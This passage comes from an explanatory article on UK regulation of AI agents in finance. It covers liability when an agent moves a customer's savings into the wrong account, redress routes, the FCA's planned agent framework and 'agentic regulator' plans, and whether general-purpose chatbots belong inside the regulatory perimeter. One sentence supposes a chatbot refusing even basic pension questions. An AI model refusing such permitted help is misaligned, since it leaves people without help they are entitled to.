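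The way the agent connects to the bank also matters. Through open banking, an authorised payment company can move money within limits the customer sets, such as a cap of £20,000 a month and transfers only between her own accounts. If an agent logs in with her password instead, the bank may mistake it for her. If fraud followed, the bank might argue she had failed to keep her password safe.

**The duties of each firm.** The old bank must carry out payments its customer has authorised, and it would not normally have to check whether another bank's account is better. The new bank must explain clearly that its rate will fall. If it put this condition where customers could easily miss it, it may have breached the Consumer Duty. If the condition was clear to a person but the agent could not read it, the bank has a better defence, though this defence will weaken as more customers use agents to choose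 their accounts.

The agent's provider made the mistake, but it may have the fewest duties. Recommending an ordinary savings account is not regulated investment advice. If the provider orders the payment itself, it probably needs authorisation as a payment firm, and the customer could argue that the Consumer Duty also covers the provider's choice of account. If a separate company handles the payment, that company may be responsible only for sending the right amount to the right account.

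To seek redress, the customer should complain to the provider first. If the provider is an authorised payment firm, she may then be able to go to the ombudsman, though the firm could argue that choosing the account was not part of the payment service. Otherwise she may have to bring a small claim in court for £360, which many people would not think worth the trouble. She can also complain to the ombudsman about the new bank's information, but she would need to show that the bank, and not only the agent, was at fault.

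Banks have their own reasons to want clearer rules on liability. According to A&O Shearman, Mills warned that a firm will probably ask the customer to confirm every step if it cannot tell who would bear a loss from another company's agent. That would protect the firm, but the agent would save the customer little effort.

### Rusu's speech and the "agentic regulator"

In her speech on 19 October, Rusu asked companies that offer general-purpose AI to add disclaimers to any financial information or advice it produces. She said these should be "clear, proportionate and consistent". Where a chatbot is outside the perimeter, this is only a request. EconoTimes reports that the FCA set no deadline.

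She also said the FCA would develop a framework for agents with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies. It would cover how an agent proves its identity, what authority a customer has given it, who is accountable, and how it carries out a transaction. In the savings case, the framework could give both banks a standard record of the customer's instructions. The FCA gave no deadline for the framework either.

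Rusu wanted major incident reporting to include significant AI failures and near misses. For example, an agent might try to send a customer's whole salary to the wrong account and be stopped only by a payment limit. The customer loses no money, but a report could warn other firms that use the same agent.

The FCA plans to use agents too. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to automate more supervisory work, analyse firms' activities and intervene faster when it finds a possible problem. This follows Mills' recommendation on supervision and extends the FCA's earlier work. Its 2024 AI Update, for example, described using AI to find possible scam websites.

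An AI agent could read thousands of firms' reports and spot rising complaints at a lender, perhaps months before human supervisors would. It could also flag well-run firms by mistake or miss a problem unlike past ones. If the FCA used one, it would need the same controls it expects of firms, including staff with the time and authority to disagree with the system.

### Should the perimeter cover general-purpose chatbots?

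Mills said the UK should review whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating as they shape decisions about money (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). He did not propose regulating them immediately.

Fair competition is one argument for extending the regulatory perimeter. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, said the Mills Review could help to maintain a level playing field for regulated firms, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. PIMFA's members would benefit from tighter rules on their competitors, but firms are treated differently. A bank has to test its chatbot's results and deal with complaints, while a technology company may influence the same decision without doing either.

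The case for protecting consumers is stronger. The FCA's surveys suggest that many people use AI for financial decisions without knowing that they have no formal route to redress. A popular chatbot can also repeat one mistake to millions of users, far more than a single bad adviser could reach.

The main argument against extending the perimeter is that people could lose useful help. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, according to Mills' report. A provider that needed authorisation to discuss money might make its chatbot refuse even basic questions, such as how a pension works. But a chatbot won't necessarily give good advice. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk told International Adviser that AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a genuine understanding of the client.

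Another objection comes from UK Finance (2025), a trade body for banks, which argued that regulators should not introduce more regulation or guidance prematurely, and should target any expectations for agents at specific points of uncertainty. The FCA also says it does not plan extra regulations for AI. A change to the perimeter is compatible with that position because it would apply existing rules to more companies.

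Disclaimers are the cheapest alternative, and they might correct some people's false belief that regulation protects them. But they would do little to help someone who reads the warning, follows bad advice anyway and has nowhere to complain.

The government could also use the designated activities regime, which Mills suggested strengthening. It allows the Treasury to name an activity and the FCA to make rules for whoever carries it on, without requiring full authorisation. For example, the FCA might require the provider of any chatbot that recommends a specific financial product to record the recommendation and offer a way to complain, but not apply these rules to a chatbot that only explains how pensions work. The regime seems a better fit for general-purpose chatbots than full authorisation, but the government would have to make separate arrangements if it wanted their users to have access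 to the ombudsman.
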